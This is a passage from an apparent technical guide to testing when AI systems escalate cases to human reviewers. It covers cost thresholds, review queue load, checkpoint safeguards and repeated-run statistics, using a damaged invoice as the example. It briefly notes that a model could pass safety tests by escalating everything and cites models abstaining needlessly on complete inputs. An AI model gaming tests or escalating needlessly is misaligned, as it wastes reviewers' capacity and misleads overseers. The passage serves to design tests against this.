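DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy. They removed the accuracy statement and measured how often the model escalated. If it escalated as often as it had when the statement put accuracy at 85 percent, they took 85 percent as its estimate. Of 304 combinations of model and condition, 201 (66 percent) showed overconfidence. This measure is indirect, since removing the statement may change a model's behaviour in other ways.

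Averages hid some large errors in the models' estimates of their own accuracy. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80 percent and its actual accuracy was 78 percent, but its estimates were 38 points too low on one group of loans and 27 points too high on one group of comments. A model's confidence also didn't predict how inclined it was to escalate, so a tester has to measure both. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average estimate, 97 percent, yet it was among the models most inclined to escalate.

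### Stating the costs

The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, and counted how often the models' choices matched the 75 percent rule. They also tried letting the models reason for longer.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

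For Qwen, neither reasoning nor stated costs helped much alone. With reasoning, Qwen predicted more accurately but escalated less, and it could apparently use the stated costs only when it could reason about them. Even in the best result, about one choice in eight was wrong. The reasoning runs used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, so their figures are less precise.

Training worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by *R* and comparing the result with 1. The trained model chose correctly in 100 percent of cases in all but one test setting, where it scored 98.3 percent. The test settings included the film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

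However, the model had learned arithmetic but nothing about its own reliability. Without the accuracy statement, it made up a figure, typically between 75 and 85 percent, and its score fell to about 84 percent. At *R* = 4, where the exact figure matters most, it scored 48 to 68 percent. A company using the model to process an invoice would therefore have to measure how often it misreads similar invoices and give it that figure.

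If the company already has that figure, ordinary software can compare it with the threshold. This may be safer, because Moon found that small open models barely used a threshold even when the prompt also stated the probability that the answer was right. They averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following it exactly. Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model, to confidence scores corrected with labelled examples. With this method, raising the threshold never increases the number of answers. But when Moon fitted the correction to one set of quiz questions and applied it to another, a 75 percent threshold gave worse results than just offering the reply "I abstain". The company should therefore base the correction on its own documents.

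### Escalation in content moderation

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied systems that check whether posts and videos break content rules. They trained a small second model to predict when the main model is wrong. The second model uses the probabilities of the main model's possible answers, the main model's stated confidence, and whether the main model chose "inconclusive evidence" (the material is unclear) or "inconclusive definition" (the rules don't cover the case). They suggest sending unclear material to senior reviewers and using the cases the rules don't cover to improve the rules.

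They priced a review by the reviewer's time and an error by the business lost when customers leave. A review cost about 64 percent as much as an error, so *R* is about 1.6 and the cost rule gives a threshold of only 36 percent.

On 1,680 English texts, the method cost less than three simpler confidence measures for all seven models tested. With GPT-4o-mini, it needed 148 reviews, compared with 331 for the cheapest simpler measure, and the reported cost was $38 instead of $132. On 1,500 videos in 12 languages, it was cheaper for six of nine models and no better for the other three.

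The savings compared with having no reviewers look too large, though. The paper puts the cost of trusting every answer at 127 dollars, so the 38-dollar cost with reviewers is a saving of 70 percent. But its formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice, because it leaves the caught error out of the total and then subtracts the cost of that error as well.

As a rough check, each error can be counted as one unit of cost. The test set contained 150 errors, so trusting everything costs 150. The new method's 148 reviews cost 95. Even if every review had caught an error, the total would be 97, a saving of about 35 percent. The published figures suggest that the reviews caught about 100 errors, which leaves 50 and brings the total to 145. The simpler measure's 331 reviews cost 212, more than all the errors. The new method is clearly better than the simpler ones, but there is little evidence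 that review saved more than it cost when an error cost only about 1.6 times as much as a review.

### "Indeterminate" can be a finished result

A case that the evidence leaves open doesn't always need human review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (*READY or Not*, 2026) make this distinction in READY, a method for working out how much human review an AI system needs to reach a chosen level of reliability. They tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as determining whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

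The system can answer "yes", "no", "indeterminate: lack of data" or "indeterminate: medically ambiguous". In 150 of the audits, the correct answer is one of the two indeterminate verdicts, and a system that gives it has succeeded. A clinician's review is a separate step that depends only on the system's stated confidence. The clinician therefore reviews a "yes" given with low confidence but need not review a "lack of data" given with high confidence.

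Two systems with almost the same accuracy can need different amounts of review. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the correct verdict in 72.5 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 72.8 percent. To reach 76 percent reliability with enough statistical certainty, Sonnet 5 needed review on 29.6 percent of cases and GPT-5.4 on 39.2 percent, because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Chatrath and colleagues warn that comparisons at a single target are noisy. Some systems state only a few confidence levels, so a small change in the target can greatly increase the number of reviews. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five levels and could meet the 76 percent target only by sending every case to review.

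The researchers also tried sending every indeterminate verdict to a clinician. On average, this policy sent 48.9 percent of cases for review, compared with 53.0 percent when confidence alone decided, although the researchers had expected it to waste reviews. Indeterminate verdicts were correct only 49 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for definite ones, so an indeterminate verdict was a useful warning of a possible error. A company may well want to use the type of verdict when choosing cases for review. It should still score the verdict separately, because a system that correctly identifies missing data has worked correctly whether or not anyone reviews the case.

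### What a fixture should specify

For the same reason, a fixture needs one field for the correct result and another for where the case should go. Both depend on the task. In this example, the accounts program accepts only one amount.

| Invoice and task | Correct result | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: "How much do we owe?" | 1,176 euros if paid within ten days, otherwise 1,200 | Back to the user, no review |
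| Conditional: enter the amount due in the accounts | No amount entered, payment date reported missing | To a clerk who can look up the date |
| Whole: enter the amount due in the accounts | 1,200 euros entered | No review |

A tester who uses a single pass mark could miss two common failures. A model might give the correct conditional answer but also escalate the case, which wastes a clerk's time. Or it might correctly flag the case for review but enter a guess of 1,176 euros, which a hurried clerk may approve.

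The cost rule can conflict with the second row. If the company pays 95 percent of its invoices within ten days and *R* is 4, entering 1,176 euros has an expected cost of a fifth of a review, so under the cost rule the model should guess. That may be a sensible policy, but the company should write it down, for example as "If the payment date is missing, assume payment within ten days." The tester can then relabel the fixture. Until someone adopts such a rule, entering 1,176 euros should still fail.

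### Unknown costs and fallible reviewers

Both cost studies assume fixed, known costs, which few companies have. The cost of an error varies from case to case. If a check costs 5 euros, a possible loss of 20 euros gives a threshold of 75 percent, while a loss of 500 euros gives 99 percent. A single threshold for all invoices would be too strict for small ones or too lax for large ones. A rough estimate can still settle many cases. If *R* is between 4 and 20, anything below 75 percent should go to a human and anything above 95 percent should not, so only the cases in between depend on the exact figure.

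The rule also assumes that the reviewer is always right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, gives a version for a helper who is right with probability *q*. It concerns a small model that hands work to a larger one, but the algebra is the same for a person. Escalating now costs *c* + (1 − *q*)*Rc*, so it is worthwhile when

*p* < *q* − 1/*R*

With *R* at 4 and a reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time, the threshold drops from 75 to 65 percent, so fewer cases go to review. But a company that must reach a fixed reliability needs more reviews when reviewers are less accurate, because each review corrects fewer mistakes. Chatrath and colleagues assumed a 90 percent success rate for their reviewers rather than measuring it. When they lowered it to 80 percent, the average share of cases sent to review rose from 53 to 76 percent.

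Reviewers may also do worse on escalated cases than on ordinary ones. A clerk who sees only the stained page of the damaged invoice has the same one-in-ten chance as the model of guessing the total, so *p* equals *q* and escalating is never worthwhile. The fixture should therefore route the case to someone who can get the supplier's copy.

Finally, a fixed threshold is suitable only if the clerk is free to review cases promptly. If a backlog delays an invoice past its ten-day discount, the company loses 24 euros on top of the clerk's time. This raises the cost of review, which lowers *R* and therefore the best threshold.

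## Does the route to a human still work when many cases arrive at once?

A review queue can work well at one level of traffic and break down at a slightly higher one. Suppose a company processes 1,000 documents an hour, and its model escalates 4 percent of them to five reviewers who each handle 10 an hour. An escalated case waits about 3.3 minutes on average before a reviewer opens it. If the model escalates 4.8 percent, the average wait is about 27 minutes. At 5.5 percent, the backlog grows without limit.

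### How a review queue works

Three numbers describe the queue. The *arrival rate* λ is the number of cases that come in per hour, the *service rate* μ is the number that one reviewer finishes per hour, and *k* is the number of reviewers. *Utilisation* is the share of the reviewers' capacity that the arrivals take up:

ρ = λ/(*k*μ)

The queue is stable only if ρ is below 1. At 5.5 percent, 55 cases arrive each hour but the reviewers can finish only 50, so the backlog grows by five an hour.

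Because cases arrive irregularly, some have to wait even when reviewers have spare capacity overall. If three reviewers have nothing to do at 10:00, they can't save that time for a rush at 10:30. With less spare capacity, each rush takes longer to clear.

The waiting times above come from a standard model called the M/M/*k* queue. It assumes that cases arrive independently and at random, that handling times follow an exponential distribution (many short cases and a few long ones), and that all the reviewers share one queue. Let *a* = λ/μ, the number of reviewers that the arrivals would keep busy. The chance that a new case has to wait is

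*P* = *B*/(*S* + *B*)

where *B* = *a*^*k* / (*k*! × (1 − ρ)) and *S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!

The average wait is *P*/(*k*μ − λ). At 4 percent, *a* is 4, *B* is 42.7 and *S* is 34.3, so *P* is 0.55. The average wait is then 0.55/(50 − 40) = 0.055 hours.

| Share escalated | Cases per hour | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40 | 80% | 55% | 3.3 minutes |
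| 4.8% | 48 | 96% | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 5.5% | 55 | 110% | Near certain | Keeps growing |

Avoidable abstentions can quickly use up the reviewers' spare capacity, because complete documents outnumber incomplete ones. If 960 of the 1,000 documents are complete and the model needlessly escalates 1 percent of them, nearly 10 extra cases arrive each hour and utilisation rises from 80 to 99 percent. The Qwen3 model that Gu and colleagues trained to stop when information was missing abstained on 5.3 percent of complete questions. At that rate, it would send the reviewers about 51 unnecessary cases an hour, more than their capacity. Song therefore recommends setting both the review queue's capacity and a limit on avoidable abstention, so that a system can't pass its safety tests by escalating everything.

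### Why bursts are worse

A single fault can produce many ambiguous cases at once. Suppose a dirty scanner smudges a batch of 100 invoices on Monday morning, and the model correctly escalates them all on top of the usual 40 cases an hour. The last invoice in the batch waits about two hours. The reviewers can clear only 10 extra cases an hour, so the queue takes 10 working hours to return to normal. Over a 40-hour week, the escalation rate rises only from 4 to 4.25 percent. The formula predicts an average wait of about 5 minutes at that rate, but the actual average would be about 20 minutes.

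Uneven handling times also lengthen the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat a team as a single server and use this formula:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × average handling time

*c*² is the variance of the handling time divided by the square of its average. In their example, a task takes one hour by hand, with a *c*² of 0.10. With an AI draft, it takes 0.85 hours on average, but *c*² rises to 1.25 because 15 percent of the drafts contain an error that escapes review and later needs a long correction. If one task arrives every two hours, the average wait is 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, which is close to the manual team's limit. The numbers are illustrative, but the same effect could easily occur with invoices, where a wrong approval may return weeks later as a dispute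 that takes all afternoon.

For irregular arrivals, Bartolucci and Vivo suggest Kingman's approximation, which replaces the 1 in (1 + *c*²) with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are. The approximation could still underestimate the effect of a dirty scanner, because it treats the gaps between arrivals as independent. A load test should therefore include a burst as well as higher average rates.

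### What happens to the reviewers

These formulas assume that reviewers work the same way however long the queue is. Bartolucci and Vivo argue that even a perfectly rational reviewer would check less carefully under load, because time spent on one case delays all the others. They derive the level of risk below which checking isn't worthwhile:

π\* = θ/(κ*K*)

θ is the cost of the delay that a unit of reviewing time causes, κ measures how quickly checking finds errors, and *K* is the cost of an error that gets through. In one example, riskier drafts become more common, which raises θ from 0.43 to 1.32 and the threshold from 10.6 to 32.9 percent. A reviewer would then approve a draft with a 30 percent chance of error without checking it. A draft with a 50 percent chance of error would get about 13 minutes of checking instead of 46. Utilisation rises only from 50 to 62 percent, so checking can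 suffer long before the queue overflows. This is theory with invented numbers, and real reviewers may behave differently.

Reviewers also get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates reviewers who improve briefly as they warm up, then get worse with each case. In a session of 100 cases, one example reviewer starts at 90 percent accuracy, rises to nearly 100 percent after 5 cases, then falls to 85 percent after about 38 cases and close to 70 percent after 75. The paper's system learns to send fewer cases to a tired reviewer. On four sets of images, it was more accurate than methods that assume human accuracy stays constant.

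The same kind of fatigue curve produced both the training and the test data, so this result doesn't show that real reviewers tire in this way. The simulated reviewers also make as many mistakes on easy cases as on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues cite a real radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical, but a single incident can't show that the workload caused the mistake.

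One possible safeguard is to limit how many cases each reviewer receives. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, introduced such limits for reviewing possible bank fraud. They set each reviewer's limit per batch, such as one day's work, because a workload that looks even over a month can still include days with more cases than a reviewer can handle. Their program, DeCCaF, assigns each case to a reviewer or the model so that the team makes as few costly mistakes as possible. The limits can change daily without retraining, for example when a reviewer is ill.

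In simulations with nine synthetic analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4 percent on average. It assigns every case in a batch at once, so the simulations don't show how limits on each reviewer's workload affect waiting times. The effect could be large. If each of the five reviewers may handle at most 60 cases a day, the team's capacity over eight hours falls from 400 to 300. At an escalation rate of 4 percent, 320 cases arrive in that time, 20 more than the team can handle.

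Apart from the radiologist, none of this evidence comes from people at work, so a company needs to measure its own reviewers.

### A load test step by step

1. *Prepare the documents.* Mix ambiguous fixtures with their twins and controls in realistic proportions, such as 40 ambiguous documents in every 1,000. Vary the suppliers and amounts, because reviewers would recognise an invoice they had already seen. Give each document its own number.
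2. *Use a test copy of the system.* It should write payments to a log instead of sending them to the bank.
3. *Run it at several rates.* For the company above, these could be 40, 48 and 55 escalated cases an hour, followed by a burst of 100. A program can play the reviewers first, which allows long runs overnight. Real reviewers then do shorter runs.
4. *Account for every case.* The number escalated must equal the number decided plus the number still waiting. If the model escalated 400 cases, reviewers decided 371 and 28 are waiting, one is missing and the test fails.
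5. *Measure the waits.* Report the median wait, the wait that 5 percent of cases exceed, and the age of the oldest open case. An average over decided cases alone can look fine while others wait for days.
6. *Measure the reviewers' accuracy.* Compare their decisions with the stored outcomes, and break the results down by queue length and hours worked.
7. *Return to the normal rate.* Record how long the backlog takes to clear.

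The twins show whether load affects the model as well as the reviewers. The model should answer a complete invoice however fast cases arrive. If the software drops attachments under load, complete invoices will start to reach the reviewers too.

A short run can understate the waits in the table, which are long-run averages. At 4.8 percent, a queue that starts empty would take days of continuous work to approach the 27-minute wait. At 5.5 percent, an hour of overload adds only about five cases to the backlog. The tester can instead start with a backlog or use a much higher rate, such as 80 cases an hour, which adds 30 cases every hour.

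Reliably detecting a drop in accuracy from 90 to 80 percent takes about 200 test cases at each load. A company can collect these results gradually by mixing cases with known answers into live work, which is called *seeding*. Airport security does this by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. The reviewers should know that seeded cases exist but not which ones they are, and the software must never carry out a seeded payment.

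Seeded cases also lengthen the queue. With one for every 20 real cases, the team sees two an hour at the normal rate, so collecting 200 takes 100 hours. The average wait rises from 3.3 to 4.8 minutes. At 48 real cases an hour, the same proportion of seeded cases would bring the total above 50 an hour and the queue would keep growing, so the company would need extra staff or fewer seeded cases at busy times.

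The seeded cases should test whether reviewers notice when the evidence is insufficient. For the damaged invoice, the right decision is to get the supplier's copy. Some cases should arrive with a wrong suggestion filled in, such as a total of 1,200 euros, to show whether hurried reviewers approve it without checking.

### Checking that cases don't get lost or approved by default

The system should also handle each case correctly while the case waits for approval. When an action needs approval, Song's method requires the system to halt and save its state as a *checkpoint*. One automated check confirms that the system halted before any *side effect*, such as a payment, and that the checkpoint is valid. A second check resumes from the checkpoint with a simulated approval and then with a simulated rejection.

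For the damaged invoice, the payment log must be empty while the case waits. If the supplier's copy shows 1,400 euros and the reviewer approves that amount, the log must contain exactly one payment of 1,400 euros. After a rejection, the log must still be empty. Under load, the tester should also resume checkpoints that have waited for hours or that the system saved before a restart.

These faults are worth causing deliberately while the system is busy.

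| Fault | How to cause it | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Lost case | Restart the queue software while cases are arriving | Every case appears exactly once after the restart |
| Missing evidence | Escalate many large scans at once | The reviewer sees the page, the question and the reason for escalation |
| Approval by timeout | Let the deadline pass without a decision | The invoice stays unpaid and someone gets an alert |
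| Double decision | Send a case twice, or have two reviewers open it | Only one decision counts, and at most one payment goes out |
| Outdated approval | Replace the invoice while the reviewer is reading it | The approval doesn't apply to the new version |

Heavy load raises the risk that the same case will be decided twice. When a busy program doesn't reply in time, the sender often tries again, and both requests may get through. Song addresses this with an *idempotency key*, an identifier that stays the same when the sender retries, so the receiving program can ignore the repeat. To prevent outdated approvals, Song ties each approval to the specific item and action the reviewer saw.

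Every handoff also needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when it expires. In Song's example, a system that screens product reviews can't reach the service that holds its policy, so it leaves the review unpublished and marks it as pending. Engineers call this *failing closed*. For an invoice, it's usually safest to leave it unpaid, but an unpaid electricity bill can eventually get the power cut off, so the system should also alert someone. Song presents these as design rules and reports no controlled experiment on them.

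### Should fewer cases go to reviewers when the queue is long?

A fixed cost threshold doesn't account for the delay each escalated case causes for those behind it. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) adds this delay to the cost of review. Its best policy escalates a case when the expected cost of acting on the model's answer is at least the cost of the review plus the cost of lengthening the queue. The cost of lengthening the queue rises with the backlog, so only riskier cases go to reviewers when the queue is long. If the model becomes less reliable, the policy escalates more cases again, as long as the added risk outweighs the added congestion.

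Wang and Rachev also prove that no escalation rule can make up for too few reviewers. Suppose safety rules require people to check 4 percent of documents normally and 10 percent when a scanner is faulty. If the scanner is faulty a tenth of the time, the five reviewers get an average of 46 cases an hour, which they can handle. If it is faulty a fifth of the time, they get 52, which is more than they can handle. The company must then break its safety rules, accept a growing backlog, hire reviewers or take in fewer documents.

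In Wang and Rachev's simulation, the best policy cost 55 percent less than a fixed threshold, but this comparison is doubtful. The fixed threshold produced an average queue of 0.22 cases. If that number includes cases under review, as it does in the model's definition, the threshold sent less than 3 percent of tasks to reviewers who could have handled 60 percent. That would be a strangely poor choice for a threshold they say they optimised.

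*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about long queues. In its main experiments, an error is penalized four times as heavily as a review, so with a fixed threshold the model would send a case to review when its confidence was below 75 percent. Adding a penalty for waiting lowers that threshold to at most about 69 percent, and it falls further as the queue grows. The queue holds eight cases, and when it is full, the model's next answer goes out unreviewed. The answers came from small Qwen models working on real mathematics and medical questions, but the experts were simulated and always right.

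Reviewing fewer cases also makes it harder to notice when the model gets worse, because the company only learns whether an answer was right if someone reviews it. In the experiments, a method that relied on the average accuracy so far sometimes overestimated accuracy early on and stopped requesting the reviews that would have corrected the estimate. A company that sends fewer cases to reviewers when many arrive at once should therefore still send them a small random sample of the rest.

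Whether to escalate less or let cases wait depends largely on how long the overload lasts. Suppose 55 cases arrive each hour and the company keeps the queue steady by letting five through unreviewed. If each has a 70 percent chance of being right and a mistake costs 20 euros, the mistakes cost 30 euros an hour on average. The company could instead let the backlog grow, paying 1 euro per waiting case per hour, until arrivals return to 40 an hour and the reviewers catch up.

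| Length of overload | Let five cases an hour through | Let cases wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 60 euros | 15 euros |
| 8 hours | 240 euros | 240 euros |
| 16 hours | 480 euros | 960 euros |

With these costs, letting cases wait is cheaper when an overload lasts less than eight hours. The result would change if a delay made the company miss an early-payment discount or if a wrong payment were hard to recover.

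Tired reviewers make escalation less worthwhile, because their mistakes add to its cost. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) includes the cost of reviewer mistakes, with separate amounts for false alarms and missed problems. If a review costs 5 euros and either kind of mistake costs 20, an escalation costs 6 euros on average when the reviewer is wrong 5 percent of the time, and 9 euros when fatigue raises that to 20 percent.

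The company should not use these calculations to decide what happens to the damaged invoice. Wang and Rachev's model and Saketos and colleagues' model both allow only two actions, accepting the AI's answer or sending the case to a person. For the damaged invoice, accepting the answer means paying a guessed total. The company can instead leave the invoice unpaid until someone gets the supplier's copy. When many cases arrive at once, it should therefore accept answers the AI is unsure of only if the evidence settles the question. The correct result for the invoice test case then stays the same at every load, although the case may wait longer.

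Often the company can shorten the queue without accepting more errors. At 48 cases an hour, a sixth reviewer would cut the average wait from 27 minutes to 2.6. Having AI draft the reviewers' decisions helps only if checking and later corrections take less time than doing the work by hand. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, checking and corrections take 0.85 hours per task instead of one hour by hand, so a team with 10 percent more work than it can handle would need AI drafts for more than 61 percent of its tasks. For the dirty scanner, the software could group the 100 smudged invoices into one case, so that one decision would send the whole batch to be rescanned.

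## How does a repeated test give a reliable verdict when outputs vary?

A model may abstain on the damaged invoice in one run and answer "1,200 euros" in the next, even if the model, the prompt and the page haven't changed. One failure therefore doesn't show that a new version is worse than the old one. The tester has to decide beforehand how many failures are too many, then repeat the test while keeping everything else the same.

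### What a fixture stores

A complete record of the damaged invoice could look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier and version | Invoice 17, version 1 |
| Input | The exact image file and its hash |
| Damage | Stain over the hundreds digit of the total, random seed 42 |
| Twin and control | The clean page; the same page with the stain over the phone number |
| Question | "How much do we owe?", sent with the company's usual prompt |
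| Acceptable outcomes | Says the digit is unreadable; gives only the range from 1,000 to 1,900 euros; escalates |
| Forbidden outcomes | Any single amount, with or without a caveat; any payment |
| Reason for the label | Ten totals fit the legible digits, and nothing else in the file shows which is right. Assumes the printed figures are correct |
| Expected confidence | At most 20 percent for any single total |
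| Expected route | To a clerk who can get the supplier's copy |
| Pass rule | All five runs give an acceptable outcome |

A *hash* is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one pixel changes the code, so a mismatch shows that the image is no longer the original. When a run fails, the written reason lets someone who has never seen the case check whether the model or the label is wrong.

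The fixture leaves out the model's version because the same fixture has to test many models. Song keeps that information in two other records. A *release manifest* lists the exact versions of the model, prompts, tools and rules that go into use together. A *run manifest* links one test run to its release manifest, inputs, tool responses and decisions. If the invoice test passes in February and fails in March, comparing the manifests narrows down the cause.

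### What triggers a rerun

Any change that could alter the reply should trigger a rerun, even if nobody has edited the company's own code. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists new model versions, prompt templates, search software and document collections as triggers. A tester of document systems should also rerun the test after changes to the parser, which converts pages into text, or to the company's policies.

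- *Model.* Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tried five versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, all now obsolete, as detectors of toxic comments. They treated each pair of versions as a possible update and used four prompts on two datasets. Accuracy fell in 58.8 percent of the combinations.
- *Prompt.* Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added general-purpose rules to a prompt for answering from documents with citations. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, went from passing 26 of 30 cases to passing 9. Stricter output instructions improved results on a different task, so the same kind of edit can help in one place and do damage in another.
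- *Retrieval.* A new search index can bring back evidence that a test case is supposed to lack, as happened with the research assistant Munin.
- *Parser.* A new converter may drop strike-through or minus signs that the old one kept.
- *Policy.* If the company decides that "within 10 days" runs from arrival, the tester first updates the expected outcomes and then reruns the cases.

Developers who call a model by its general name can receive updates without notice. In one such update, which Ma and colleagues studied, accuracy with the simplest prompt fell from 76.7 to 67.1 percent on one dataset, while accuracy with a prompt containing examples rose. A company should therefore also rerun its fixtures on a schedule, such as every week.

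To limit the cost, Song proposes running 5 to 15 percent of the tests after each change, including every safety and compliance case, and the full set before a release. Song also advises against substituting a cheaper model in these tests, because models differ in how they follow instructions. Zhou's framework and Song's schedule are both proposals, presented without controlled experiments showing that they catch more faults than other plans would.

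### Why the same model can pass and fail

A language model generates its reply one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so identical inputs should produce identical replies.

A model may give different outputs for the same input because computers round their results, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. A computer that kept only three significant digits would calculate (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale. Providers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions.

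The difference is usually too small to change the reply. But if "The" and "A" are almost equally probable as the first word, it can determine whether the model replies "The total is 1,200 euros" or "A stain hides the hundreds digit." Song and Commey both name rounding and batching as causes, but neither measures how often these change a reply.

### Passing every run

Song handles this variation with pass^k, a measure from tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark for AI systems that use tools. Under pass^k, a case passes only if all *k* runs succeed. Song recommends three to five runs and requires every case to pass when the rule concerns safety or abstention. The related measure pass@k gives credit if *any* run succeeds, so it suits questions about what a model can do at its best. A model that guesses on the damaged invoice half the time would pass 97 percent of tests under pass@5 but only 3 percent under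 pass^5.

If a case succeeds with probability *p* on each run, independently of the other runs, it passes all *k* runs with probability *p*ᵏ. A case that succeeds 95 percent of the time therefore passes all five of five runs with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent.

| Success rate per run | Passes 5 runs | Passes 20 runs | All of 50 such cases pass 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 78% |
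| 99% | 95% | 82% | 8% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | Almost never |
| 80% | 33% | 1% | Almost never |

Running each test more times catches more faults but also causes more false alarms. Suppose a company runs each of 50 fixtures five times, accepts a model that succeeds 99 percent of the time on each, and blocks a release if any run fails. It would block 92 percent of releases even if the model never changed, and mistakes by the judge would add more false alarms. Five runs would still miss some real faults. If a new version started guessing on one invoice 20 percent of the time, that invoice would pass all five runs about a third of the time.

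Testing in two stages helps reduce false alarms. If a fixture fails any of its five runs, the tester runs it 60 more times on each version, old and new. Suppose the old version never fails and the new one fails six times. Two equally reliable versions would produce such a lopsided result only about 3 percent of the time, so this is good evidence that the new version is worse. If both fail once or twice, the new version probably didn't cause the problem, but the company still has to decide whether that failure rate is acceptable.

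The tester must set the number of extra runs in advance and count them all. Repeating the five-run test until it passes makes it more likely to miss failures. With up to three attempts, the invoice that fails 20 percent of the time passes the test 70 percent of the time instead of 33 percent.

Detecting rare failures takes more runs, and the weekly reruns can supply them. Five runs a week add up to 60 in 12 weeks. A fixture that fails 5 percent of the time would probably pass all five runs in any single week, but it has a 95 percent chance of failing at least once in the 12 weeks.

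### How much does a clean result prove?

Even 60 successes in a row don't prove that a model never fails. If its true failure rate were 5 percent, the chance of 60 independent successes would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 percent. That is unlikely enough to make a rate above 5 percent doubtful, but a rate of 2 or 3 percent would fit the result quite well. In general, after *n* independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at the usual 95 percent confidence level is

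1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

It takes about 300 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 percent.

Independence matters here because running one invoice 60 times shows how reliably the model handles that invoice, while running 60 invoices once each gives some evidence about invoices of that kind. Suppose the model handles printed totals perfectly but always guesses on handwritten ones, which appear on 5 percent of damaged invoices. A random sample of 60 damaged invoices would miss the problem only 4.6 percent of the time. Running 12 invoices five times each also makes 60 runs, but it would miss the problem 54 percent of the time, because there are only 12 chances to include a handwritten total.

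Statisticians estimate how many independent trials a set of repeated runs is worth with this formula:

effective trials = *nk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of cases, *k* the number of runs of each, and ρ the correlation between runs of the same case. If ρ is 0, the 60 runs count as 60 independent trials. If ρ is 0.9, they are equivalent to about 13 independent trials, and a result with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of about 21 percent. Copies of one invoice with new names and amounts are also partly correlated, because they share a layout.

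Runs of a single case can depend on each other too. A provider may store a reply and return it again for an identical request, so 60 requests produce one reply and 59 copies. The tester should switch off this caching and spread the runs over time. Song also clears the system's memory between cases so one case can't influence the next.

### Comparing the old version with the new

When both versions run on the same cases, the informative cases are those where the verdict changes. *McNemar's test* uses only these. Let *b* be the number of cases that the old version passes and the new one fails, and *c* the number that change the other way. Song gives the formula as

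χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the versions were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. Suppose the old version passes 170 of 200 cases and the new one passes 160, with 14 cases changing from pass to fail and 4 from fail to pass. The value is (10 − 1)²/18 = 4.5, so the decline is probably real. A test that ignored the pairing would only compare 85 percent with 80 percent, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in five.

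Each case counts once in this comparison. Five runs of one invoice produce a single verdict under pass^5, so counting them as five cases would overstate the evidence.

For small numbers, Song recommends an exact version of McNemar's test, which treats each changed case as a coin toss. If five fixtures get worse and none gets better, the probability of a split that uneven by chance is 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6 percent, which is above the usual 5 percent limit for significance. A company that blocked releases only on a significant result would therefore release a version that guesses on five invoices the old one handled correctly. McNemar's test is useful for judging overall quality, but a non-significant result doesn't justify accepting individual failures that cost money.

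### Single cases or groups?

Ma and colleagues argue against treating each case as its own test. Across their updates, 10.9 percent of individual predictions went from right to wrong. Of the updates that improved overall accuracy, 87.9 percent broke at least one correct prediction, so requiring every correct prediction to stay correct would have blocked them. But an overall average hides which kinds of cases got worse. In a set of discussions among software developers, toxic discussions made up only 42.5 percent of the set but accounted for 90 percent of the broken predictions.

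Repeated runs wouldn't have predicted most of the cases that broke when the model version changed. Ma and colleagues ran each input 20 times at a temperature above zero, and 63.8 percent of the broken predictions were on inputs where the model gave the same answer every time. A test case that passes 20 runs in a row on one version still needs testing on the next.

One solution is to divide the test set into groups of related cases and fail a version when a group's score drops by more than a set amount. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) automates this for AI systems that repair software. It sorts 500 repair tasks into groups of 5 to 19 in which the system had behaved similarly and had mostly succeeded or mostly failed, then compares results before and after four changes.

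| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| First prompt change | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
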